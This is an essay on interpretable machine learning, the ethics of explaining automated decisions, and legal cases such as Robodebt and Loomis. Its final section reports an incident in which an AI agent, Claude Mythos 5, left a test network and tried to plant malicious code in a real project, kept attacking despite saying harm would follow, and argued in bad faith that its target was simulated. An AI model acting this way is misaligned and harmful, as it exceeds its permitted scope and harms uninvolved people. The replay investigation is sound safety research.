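*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. The EBM did best overall, but most of the others had no consistent ranking on the classification datasets. One method, which searches for the best small decision tree, produced much smaller trees than ordinary training and was only slightly less accurate, but took about a hundred times as long. The extra time is not a problem for a bank that trains a model only a few times a year.

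Additive models are weakest at handling interactions between facts, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that better accuracy requires terms for combinations of facts. A plot can show two facts together, but nobody can draw a readable plot of seven. Whether a readable model is much less accurate than an opaque one therefore depends on the dataset, and a lender would have to test a good readable model on its own records to find out.

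### Language and images

No readable model competes with deep networks at language or image recognition, where Baesens and colleagues call deep learning's lead "uncontested". The inputs largely explain this lead. People choose the columns of a loan table, so a rule can use a meaningful input such as income directly. A photograph of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 inputs, and a rule about the brightness of one pixel would be useless for recognizing a bird, which can appear anywhere in the picture. A model first has to identify features such as wings and beaks from the pixels, and nobody has written rules that do this nearly as well as a trained network.

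Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision, but argues that engineers can build some readability into the network. Her example is a bird classifier with an added layer of prototypes, which are parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes and chooses the species from the weighted similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks researchers built them from.

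The network's comparisons are part of its calculation, so they explain its output more faithfully than a saliency map computed afterwards. A birdwatcher can see that the network matched the throat in one picture to the throat in another. But ordinary deep layers still compute the similarity, so the birdwatcher can't tell whether the match depended on colour, shape or the lighting.

### Trees drawn from networks, and networks joined to rules

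Some researchers keep the network and derive a decision tree from it. They judge the tree by its size and by its fidelity, the share of cases in which it matches the network's decision. A smaller tree can have lower fidelity, as the loan network shows. A tree with the single question "Does the applicant have a steady income?" matches the network on seven of the eight kinds of applicant, a fidelity of 87.5 per cent. It differs on applicants with a steady income, high debt and missed payments, whom the network refuses. The bank's tree has three questions and matches the network on all eight kinds.

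Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik tested this idea on real networks in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). Their program, Trepan, makes up cases, has the network classify them, and uses the results to choose the tree's questions. Because it can make up more cases, it does not run out of examples as the branches get longer. On four tasks, including heart disease and voting records, the trees gave the same classification as the networks for roughly 86 to 96 per cent of new cases. Each tree had about ten questions, some of them compound, such as whether at least two of three conditions held.

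Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton tried something similar with handwritten digits in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017). Their network classified 99.2 per cent of the test images correctly. A tree eight questions deep reached 94.5 per cent when trained on the correct labels and 96.8 per cent when trained on the network's outputs. The tree had up to 255 questions, and each used a weighted sum of all the pixels in the image. Anyone could follow a path of eight steps, but the questions, like a network's hidden units, were not expressed in ordinary terms.

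Engineers can also restrict the network itself. *NODE-GAM* (2021) describes a deep network with an additive structure, which lets people plot the effect of each input or pair of inputs. The network performed about as well on tabular data as other deep networks. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a foundation model that predicts by taking a weighted average of known outcomes, with more weight on similar cases. A bank using such a model could show a refused applicant which earlier borrowers had the most weight in the prediction, but it would still have to explain why the model rated them as similar to the applicant.

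Another approach divides the work between a neural network and a set of rules. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A rule-based program deduces everything it can from the diagram. If this doesn't produce a proof, a language model adds a point or line, and the program runs again. The finished proof justifies the answer, because anyone can check each step. It does not explain why the network chose a particular point or line, but a mathematician can accept the proof without knowing this.

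Lending has no such rules of proof. A bank could have a network read an applicant's documents and pass the income and debts to a readable formula. Staff could check those figures against the documents, and the formula would show how the figures led to the decision. This would work only if nothing else from the network influenced the decision.

### Do people notice a clear model's mistakes?

Readable models are supposed to help people follow good predictions and reject bad ones. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this. About 3,800 people in the United States, recruited online, estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model.

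The model was a linear formula that used either two or eight facts about an apartment. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, except for one unusual apartment for which the two formulas gave different predictions. Differences in behaviour could therefore come only from how the researchers presented the model. In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

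People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing its predictions. On ordinary apartments, however, they followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-fact black box followed theirs. In the first experiment, they reported more confidence in their model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this didn't change their estimates. Most people would have been more accurate on these apartments if they had copied the model.

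The researchers also included apartments that the model badly overpriced. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than one of the same size with a single bathroom. A careful reader of the formula might have spotted this.

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Result for the apartment with three bathrooms |
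|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | none | people who saw the formula corrected the mistake less |
| 2 | 750 | prices reduced to typical US levels | people who saw the formula corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | participants made their own estimates before they met the model | no significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | half saw a warning about the unusual layout | people who saw the formula corrected it less, but only without the warning |

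Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the odd layout because the formula gave them too much to look at. The fourth experiment supports this, since a simple warning removed the difference. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight facts and their weights were also the worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating ordinary prices.

The participants were members of the public pricing apartments with a linear formula, and loan officers or doctors might behave differently. Transparency did help the researchers, who chose the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see from the formula where it would fail. The pneumonia researchers also found the asthma error by studying a model, before any doctor had to use it on a patient. Both cases suggest that readable models are more useful to people who examine them in advance than to people making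 one decision after another.

### Explanations that persuade

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, studied which kind of explanation people find convincing by asking 20 practising auditors to evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system. The system offered three types of explanation. A trace listed the steps behind a conclusion, much as MYCIN did. A justification gave the grounds for those steps, which Swartout had tried to supply with XPLAIN. A strategy explanation described the overall plan, which Clancey had found missing from MYCIN.

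Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's advice, and justifications changed their attitudes most. This fits Clancey's and Swartout's view that professionals want the reasons for a rule as well as the rule. But twenty auditors is a small sample, and the study measured acceptance, so a justification that persuaded an auditor to accept bad advice would have counted as effective.

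Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) measured that risk in a controlled experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. The 308 participants answered factual questions with the help of a language model's responses, some of which were wrong. Adding an explanation made people rely more on a response whether or not it was correct. They relied less on wrong responses that came with sources or a self-contradictory explanation, because both gave them something to check.

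A person refused a loan is in a different position from someone deciding whether to take advice. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) studied the applicant's position with 267 participants and an imagined loan application. They varied whether the applicant received an explanation, whether a person oversaw the decision and whether the applicant could contest it. Explanations made participants think the bank had informed them more fairly, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either judgement. Participants rated how fair the process seemed, so the experiment did not test whether an explanation would help a real applicant get a wrong decision reversed.

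## Why accountability calls for reasons: the moral arguments

An explanation may make a bank's refusal seem fair to applicants even if the bank did not owe them an explanation. Whether the bank owed them one is a moral question that their ratings of fairness cannot settle.

In 1979 an IBM presentation included a slide with the warning that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, reproduces it. The warning has nothing to do with opacity, since it applies to any computer program, including the bank's three-question decision tree. Anyone who thinks that neural networks pose a special problem needs an argument in which their opacity makes a difference. The usual one runs roughly as follows:

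1. Anyone who makes an important decision about a person owes that person reasons for it.
2. These must be the reasons that actually led to the decision.
3. When an opaque system makes the decision, nobody knows those reasons.
4. So nobody can give them to the person, and nobody can fully answer for the decision.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a bank that refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. The bank hides nothing. It shows her the 100,000 numbers that represent her, the network's ten layers of 128 units, and its some 150,000 weighted connections, and it lets her watch the calculation. Lucie asks whether the problem was her low income, some late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank can point to each of these facts in the data, but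 it cannot tell her how the network weighed them.

### Does the bank owe Lucie reasons?

Müller observes that people who ask why a bank turned them down want a justification as well as a causal account. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that they often have a right to a justification. The argument rests on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to influence the rules they live under, plan around them and contest mistakes. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of this because nobody tells him the charge or the rules. Vredenburgh's real example is a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify low-performing teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why.

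In Vredenburgh's account, an interest supports a right if the interest is weighty and under threat, the proposed protection is necessary, and the burden it imposes is tolerable. The right to explanation holds only against institutions that have power over people and that people cannot realistically avoid.

Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations, even though evidence of unfairness is sometimes enough to challenge a decision. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. With that one piece of evidence, his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. But most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father, Vredenburgh points out. An applicant rejected because of her credit score cannot easily object unless she knows that the employer treats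 the score as a sign of trustworthiness, a link that is doubtful.

Reuben Binns and Jocelyn Maclure base the demand for reasons on public reason, the idea that those who exercise power must justify it on grounds that all reasonable citizens could accept. Buijsman (2026) reports in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that Seth Lazar thinks power exercised through AI needs explanation to be democratically legitimate, even when the results are good. On either view, Lucie's bank might owe her reasons even if she did not plan to appeal.

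Other philosophers reject a general right to an explanation. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that no such right exists in most cases, even one based on public reason. Cordasco and Véliz (2026) argue that explanations can serve self-advocacy only if they are true and others can check them. Some decision-makers must discover their criteria as they go, like a publisher who recognises a good manuscript only on reading it, and requiring full explanations from them would make their decisions worse. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right, though legality, fairness or trust may still call for explanations in particular cases.

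This objection is weaker for parole and credit than for publishing. A parole board must apply legal criteria set before the hearing. Lenders can also state their criteria in advance, and as the comparison of credit models showed, a readable formula can be nearly as accurate as the best network. The duty to give reasons therefore seems to hold for decisions like Lucie's, though it may not extend to every institutional decision.

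### Is a reliable system enough?

Several philosophers of medicine think that accuracy matters more than reasons. Buijsman quotes Alex John London, who points out that doctors often don't have a theory of why a treatment works. London argues that in such fields, choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one harms patients, because some diseases go undiagnosed. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly hold that a doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose from an opaque system if the system is reliable. For them, reliability requires both a high test score and grounds for experts to think that the inputs bear on the question. A program that inferred criminality from photographs of faces would therefore fail however well it scored.

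Buijsman compares this position to John Rawls's account of imperfect procedural justice, in which a criminal trial is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. The objection is that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, because people usually decide what to do with its output. In an experiment by Max Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time alone and 53.9 per cent with the help of an AI that was right 86 per cent of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the AI's was different. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters. Those with an 85 per cent accurate system put in less effort and made worse choices than those with a 75 per cent accurate one.

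These experiments support testing the whole process more than they support requiring explanations. Buijsman acknowledges that standard explanation methods have done little to improve people's decisions, although a few studies found benefits from explanations designed to make the AI's answer easier to check. A hospital could instead measure how often its doctors are right when they use the system. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still produced better results, an argument from outcomes would give no reason to reject it.

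Reliability is a good defence in medicine because doctor and patient usually agree on what counts as success and can later see whether the treatment worked. But Lucie could accept that SmartCredit ranks borrowers well and still object to a bank that judges her by her taste in films. As Buijsman notes, people can dispute the reasoning behind a decision while agreeing on all the facts, but only if they know what the reasoning was.

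### The actual reasons or merely good ones

Suppose the bank tells Lucie that it refused her because her income was too low. Her income was low enough to justify a refusal, but the network's output depended on her late payments. She finds a better-paid job and applies again, and the network refuses her again. The stated reason misled her because it had played no part in the decision. An invented reason can also hide one that the bank would be ashamed to admit.

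The actual reasons for a decision need not include everything that happened inside the decision-maker. Vredenburgh argues that people can usually hold an institution to account if they know the rules it applies and the grounds for those rules, without knowing any official's motives. For example, the Australian government used a program that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of seasonal work and nothing in the other six would appear to earn $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they had no income and were entitled to benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could challenge mistaken debts without an explanation of how the program had handled their own case.

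The Australian example gives less support to opaque systems than it may seem to, because the method was one line of arithmetic and the program used the published rule. For neural networks, Vredenburgh suggests building a simpler model with explicit rules and testing whether it gives the same outputs. Rudin's objection to such substitutes applies too, since Lucie could not tell whether the simple model matched the network in her case.

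Vredenburgh recognises this difficulty and proposes that the answer depend on what is at stake. An institution that imposes serious harms on people, or distributes things they are entitled to, may not use an opaque procedure that gives them no chance to learn how to satisfy its rules. If it distributes benefits, such as jobs, a more abstract explanation may be enough. The stricter standard applies to parole, and to credit where people are entitled to it on fair terms, as Vredenburgh takes US credit law to assume.

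This leaves a weaker requirement than the original argument's. The bank has to state the criteria its system actually applied, but not every step of the calculation.

Researchers have already used verifiers and attribution graphs to find some of the reasons behind opaque systems' outputs, so it is also too strong to claim that nobody can know them. A bank might discover which facts decided Lucie's case, but with 100,000 inputs and current methods, it could not promise this to every applicant.

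### Human decision-makers are opaque too

John Zerilli and colleagues object that critics apply a double standard. Nobody can read a loan officer's reasons from their neurons, and people are often wrong about why they decided something. Many of the physicians Clancey's team questioned could not justify rules they followed every day. By this argument, we should not demand more from machines than we accept from people.

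Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply that some situations justify a higher standard for algorithms. Scale may be one reason, since a single model can apply the same bad criterion to millions of applicants. A more important reason is that people take on a commitment when they state their reasons. Suppose a parole board writes that it refused to release a prisoner because he had nowhere to live. The board members may be deceiving themselves about their motives, but the prisoner can show that he has a home, and a court can decide whether homelessness was a good enough reason. If the board then releases someone else who has nowhere to live, it will have to explain the difference. An explanation that software generates for a network's output does not constrain the network's next output in this way.

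Buijsman argues that even imperfect human explanations give other people something to judge. Maclure adds that public institutions are designed to compensate for the limits of individual minds, for example by having several people deliberate together.

In one respect, a network's decisions are easier to examine than a person's. Anyone with access to a network can change the defendant's age in the input and run it again, whereas nobody can return a judge to an earlier state of mind to find out how she would have decided if the defendant had been ten years older.

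Müller notes that we do not expect complete transparency from people, but do expect the fullest justifications where the stakes are high, as in court. Critics who want an account of everything inside a network can therefore fairly be accused of a double standard. That accusation has less force against the demand that somebody state the reasons for a decision and stand by them. The bank could meet this demand for SmartCredit's decisions only if it knew the reasons for them.

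### The responsibility gap

People can sometimes take the blame for a decision they cannot explain. Bechtel (1996), in *Responsibility and Decision Making in the Era of Neural Networks*, considered whether designers should take the blame when their systems behave in ways they could not foresee. The philosopher Larry May had suggested comparing designers to drunk people, whom we hold responsible for getting drunk even if they could not predict what they would do next. Bechtel preferred to compare them to parents, whom we don't blame for the acts of their adult children if they did their best to bring them up well. On this view, designers who have taken due precautions should not be responsible for what their systems do.

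The comparison with parents has a weakness. We can excuse parents partly because their adult children can answer for themselves, which SmartCredit cannot do. A bank also runs its network every day for its own profit and can switch it off.

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that nobody is responsible for what some machines do. People can justly be held responsible only for what they knew about and could control. With an ordinary machine, the operator learns from the manual what it will do, and so takes over control from the manufacturer. A machine that keeps learning after delivery may do things that neither of them could predict. Matthias imagines lifts in an office tower that adapt to the traffic, usually with neural networks. One day they strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that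 the lifts' average performance will approach the best possible, but Matthias replies that this statistical fact does not settle who is responsible for a particular failure.

Matthias contrasts neural networks with expert systems, whose rules people can inspect and correct at any time. But the lifts in his example are unpredictable largely because they keep learning while in use. A bank can fix its network's weights, test that version and use it unchanged. This narrows the responsibility gap without making the network any more transparent.

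People can also be responsible for deciding to use the machine. Matthias concedes in a note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts that learn without adequate warning. He thinks society cannot do without learning machines, because tasks such as traffic control are too complex for simpler programs. That argument does not apply to credit or parole, where readable models exist and people made the decisions before any model did, so a bank that chooses an opaque model can be asked why.

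Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the real difficulty is an abundance of responsible people rather than a lack of them. Wood and Rebera (2026), writing mainly about the military in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good practical judgement and know enough about what the systems do. They also warn that a human supervisor may lack the time or understanding to intervene, in which case having one adds little.

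In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing, which may help explain why none of the many people responsible comes forward. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, updates the barriers.

One barrier to accountability is the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say whose fault a failure was. Developers now often add to the difficulty by building on a model that another company trained. Another barrier is the habit of treating bugs as natural hazards. If a system for detecting skin cancer is 94 per cent accurate, its developers can dismiss any missed cancer as one of the expected errors. People also use the computer as a scapegoat, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Finally, software companies own and profit from their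 products while disclaiming liability in the terms that customers accept.

All of these barriers can exist without an opaque model. Nissenbaum described them when most software consisted of instructions that people had written, and replacing SmartCredit with a decision tree would not remove them. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through many hands as a technical problem that people can address, not a limit on what anyone can know. Opacity does make some of the excuses more believable, because a manager who blames the computer is harder to contradict when nobody can point to the faulty rule.

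### Outputs that anyone can check

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues have proposed a way to verify how an institution reached its decisions without making it disclose its model. Before considering any applications, the bank publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters computed from its model. The string does not reveal the model, but the bank cannot later pass off a different model as the one it committed to. When the bank refuses Lucie, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model gives this result for her data and reveals nothing else about the model.

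Lucie then knows that the bank did not invent a special rule to exclude her. The method works as well for a network as for a decision tree, since nobody has to understand the model. But it does not give her a reason for the refusal, and a bank that consistently applied an unfair model would pass the test. Others have used the phrase "accountable algorithms" for work of this kind. Cooper and colleagues object to it because the people who own and operate an algorithm are the ones who owe an account.

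Some outputs of opaque systems include their own justification, as AlphaGeometry's proofs do. If a network writes its proof in a formal language, a simple program can check every step. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. One result shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. People don't have to trust Claude's reasoning, but they still have to decide whether this is the property they care about, since it leaves out larger inputs.

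No such program can check a refusal of parole, because a checker needs an exact statement of what the output must achieve, such as "This program never makes a memory error." Whether a prisoner should stay in prison depends on what he would do if released, how much risk the public should bear and how much his liberty is worth. If he stays in prison, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right, and no formal rule settles how to weigh the public's risk against his liberty. Nor can a program check the bank's refusal to give Lucie a mortgage, since the bank will never find out whether she would have repaid it.

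Parts of these decisions can still be checked. A clerk can confirm that a prisoner has not yet served the minimum term. If the network is small enough, a verifier might prove that changing an applicant's recorded gender never changes the verdict. This would rule out recorded gender as a reason for a refusal, but it would not justify the refusal, and other facts in the file could still act as proxies for gender.

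Buijsman proposes using opaque systems in roles where people can explain the final decision without referring to the system. For example, a network might search a prisoner's file for passages about housing or treatment, and the board could read those passages and write its own reasons. The network would help to find grounds for the decision, as networks help to find proofs, and the board would justify it. This would work only if the board really decided on those grounds and had some assurance that the search had not missed passages in the prisoner's favour.

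### Answering for one verdict and for a whole system

People can find many failures of opaque systems by examining only their inputs and outputs. Kun describes audits modelled on studies of housing discrimination, in which two people who differ in one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord. An auditor can submit thousands of real applications to a credit model twice, changing only the applicant's age, and count how many decisions change. Engineers can diagnose some mistakes from the outputs. When Tesla's software slowed cars on the motorway because it had classified the full moon as an orange traffic light, the moon's shape and colour made the cause fairly obvious.

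Such tests let the public challenge a system as a whole. Buijsman points out that they are much less useful to someone who disputes a single decision, because a generally acceptable system can still get a particular case wrong. Opacity is therefore a greater obstacle to accountability for individual decisions than for the system as a whole.

| What someone has to answer for | What they need | Effect of an opaque model |
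|---|---|---|
| The verdict on one person | the criteria that decided the case | often prevents an answer |
| A mistake that keeps recurring | its cause | makes the cause harder to find, though tests may reveal a pattern |
| The system's overall record | results from many cases | little |
| Use of the same model for everyone | a commitment and proofs | none |
| Compensation for harm | a rule about who pays | little, unless the victim must prove fault |
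| The choice to deploy the system | records of what the institution knew and which alternatives it had | none |

Compensation is only part of accountability. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability and so overlook the duty to answer for what one has done. An insurer could pay Lucie for the house she lost without anyone telling her why the bank had refused her.

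The choice to deploy is the most important entry in the table for institutions that owe reasons for each decision. A parole board that adopts an opaque system to decide its cases knows that prisoners will ask for reasons and that it may have none to give. It cannot later use the system's opacity as an excuse, because it chose the system knowing this. May's comparison with drunkenness therefore fits such a board better than Bechtel's comparison with parenthood.

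## How opaque decisions have been answered for: cases and law

Courts and public inquiries have made institutions answer for computer decisions that the people affected could not get explained. Four of the best-known disputes concerned home care in Arkansas, teachers' jobs in Houston, a prison sentence in Wisconsin and welfare debts in Australia. None of them involved deep learning, so they help separate the problems caused by neural networks from those caused by secrecy or bad administration.

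### Care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers who help elderly and disabled people at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Until the end of 2015, nurses decided how many hours of help each person needed, using their own judgement. The state's Department of Human Services then switched to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs). Nurses still recorded each person's condition, but a program used those records to sort people into groups that largely determined their hours. The program worked much like a decision tree, so anyone with the rules could have traced a case through it.

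The people whose care hours were cut did not have the rules used to set them. Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* summarises one lawsuit in which people with profound physical disabilities alleged that the switch had cut their care by an average of 43 per cent. In a federal case, Judge D. Price Marshall ruled that the department had not given adequate notice of how it now set the hours, according to *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) by Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the claimants.

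The litigation also showed that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy and given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. A nurse who knew the patient would probably have noticed the error. The rules were readable, but that didn't protect anyone while no one was checking the program against them.

In May 2018 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule on its use. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* says this was because the department's public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change of method. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2018) reported that a week later Griffen again ordered the department to stop and to explain why he should not hold it in contempt of court. About 8,800 people depended on the programme.

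The department could not return to the old system because the federal government found the nurses' judgement less acceptable than the algorithm. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* quotes an email in which a federal Medicaid official refused to approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion".

The department adopted an emergency rule that let it keep the algorithm. Griffen held the department in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that finding in 2019 by five votes to two because the emergency rule satisfied his original order, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The department settled a later lawsuit over cuts in the same programme by agreeing to pay $460,000 and promising changes, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

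The state had to account for how it introduced the algorithm and what it told people. The judges did not ask for a model that was easier to understand, and it is unclear what such a model would have looked like.

### Trade secrets in Houston and Wisconsin

Houston's school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the company SAS. The model estimates a teacher's effect by comparing pupils' test results with those predicted from their earlier scores. Courthouse News reports that, after introducing the model in 2012, the district announced a goal of dismissing 85 per cent of the teachers rated ineffective. Teachers facing dismissal had a right to hear the evidence in enough detail to show any errors in it. But SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and would not share them with the teachers or even the district, so the district could not check the scores it used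 to judge teachers.

The teachers' union sued. Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas weighed the "understandable secrecy" of commercial algorithms against due process in his *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). Due process is the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes away something like a job. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. Mistakes were also hard to correct, because the model rated teachers relative to one another and changing one score could alter the rest.

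Smith rejected the argument that the ratings were too irrational for the district to use, but he let the claim about unfair procedure go forward. He did not think SAS had to publish its method, since the district could stop using the algorithm to dismiss teachers if it had to stay secret. The parties settled later in 2017. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

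The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of risk scores at sentencing even though their developer would not disclose how it calculated them. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in 2013 to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, the proprietary tool whose accuracy a list of three short rules has since matched. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the scores put him at high risk on all three of the tool's measures, and the judge relied on them along with other considerations.

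An appeal court asked the Wisconsin Supreme Court whether this violated Loomis's right to due process, partly because he could not challenge a secret method. In 2016 all seven justices said it did not, provided judges observed certain limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the report must include a warning that the company keeps its method secret. The justices noted that Loomis could at least check the answers the score was based on. His sentence stood, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

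A warning that the method is secret does not help a defendant find out whether the score is wrong. The ruling relies instead on the sentencing judge, who still has to give reasons. In a separate opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson added that a judge who considers such a score must put "a meaningful process of reasoning" on the record. She also complained that the lawyers on both sides had been able to tell the court little about how COMPAS worked. The company could have fixed that with one disclosure, since the obstacle was its commercial interest, not the mathematics.

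### Robodebt

Robodebt, the Australian welfare scheme described earlier, averaged income only by dividing a person's yearly total by 26, so it had no secret formula worth protecting. From 2015 the government used this method to claim that people with irregular work had received too much in benefits.

Recipients who disputed a debt often had to produce payslips from years before. The government left them to disprove the debt, even though its averaged income figure was no evidence of what they had earned in any particular fortnight. Internal legal advice had warned in 2014 that the law did not allow debts to be calculated from averaged income.

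The scheme collapsed when the government had to defend its legality in court. Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt had no lawful basis. A class action followed, and the judge who approved its settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, examined the conduct of named ministers and officials and reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

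Robodebt is the clearest case of a decision that could be explained but not justified. The scheme did great harm with a calculation that anyone could follow. The royal commission had to use emails, legal advice and testimony to find out who had known the scheme was unlawful and why they had carried on.

### Replaying what Mythos 5 did

On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered an incident involving a trained neural network. AISI was measuring how well AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer, could break into a simulated network. It had given them access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters (UK AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). One agent, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, left the simulated network and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project whose maintainer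 had nothing to do with the test.

The attempt failed, but in August AISI still did not know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it may have mistaken them for part of the exercise.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident. An agent on a long task regularly replaces its record of earlier steps with a summary. The researchers produced such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code. They could then edit the summary and restart the model as though it had learned different facts. A separate program made up realistic responses to the model's commands, so nothing the model did reached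 the internet.

The researchers wrote 16 edits, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test or that the agent was on the real internet. With each edited summary, they let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns in some runs, and in others asked it directly about the maintainer and about what the test allowed.

| Change to the summary | Mythos 5's answers when asked | Mythos 5's conduct when it continued |
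|---|---|---|
| about 4 edits | usually that an attack would do real harm and was out of scope | attacked |
| 16 edits | still more often that it would do harm | attacked in every run |
| 16 edits and a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | not reported | attacked in 3 of 25 runs |

If Mythos 5 had attacked only because its information indicated that the target was simulated, the edits should have stopped it. They hardly changed its behavior until the researchers added an explicit prohibition, and even that did not always work. This test is like changing one fact in a loan application and running the model again, and it needs no access to the weights.

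The model's answers about harm and its attacks came from separate runs. They show that it responded inconsistently to the same information, but not that it reached a judgement and then acted against it. Some news reports oversimplified this. *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes the model as agreeing that an attack would be harmful and then going ahead. The number of models with a clear mismatch also depended on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that an attack would do harm. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear for just three.

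The researchers read the chain of thought and found that, depending on the model, between 11 and 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack contained some explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5's reasoning also included bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file.

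Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted them in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. Every one they found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the task to continue. Mythos 5 used the most, exceeding even less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the claim that the target was simulated was more of an excuse for the attack than its cause.

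That explanation is substantial, and it corrected the one the model had offered. But it relies heavily on text the model wrote, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no clear way to verify it. The experiments with hints showed that a chain of thought can leave out what influenced an answer. The replays established what the conduct did and did not depend on, but could not show what the network represented about the maintainer while it was attacking.

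Järviniemi and colleagues also could not establish what caused the conduct. They suspect that training favoured finishing the task, but they lacked the details of the training process needed to test this. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The attack therefore depended on something about Mythos 5 and not only on the situation, but the comparison cannot identify what that was.

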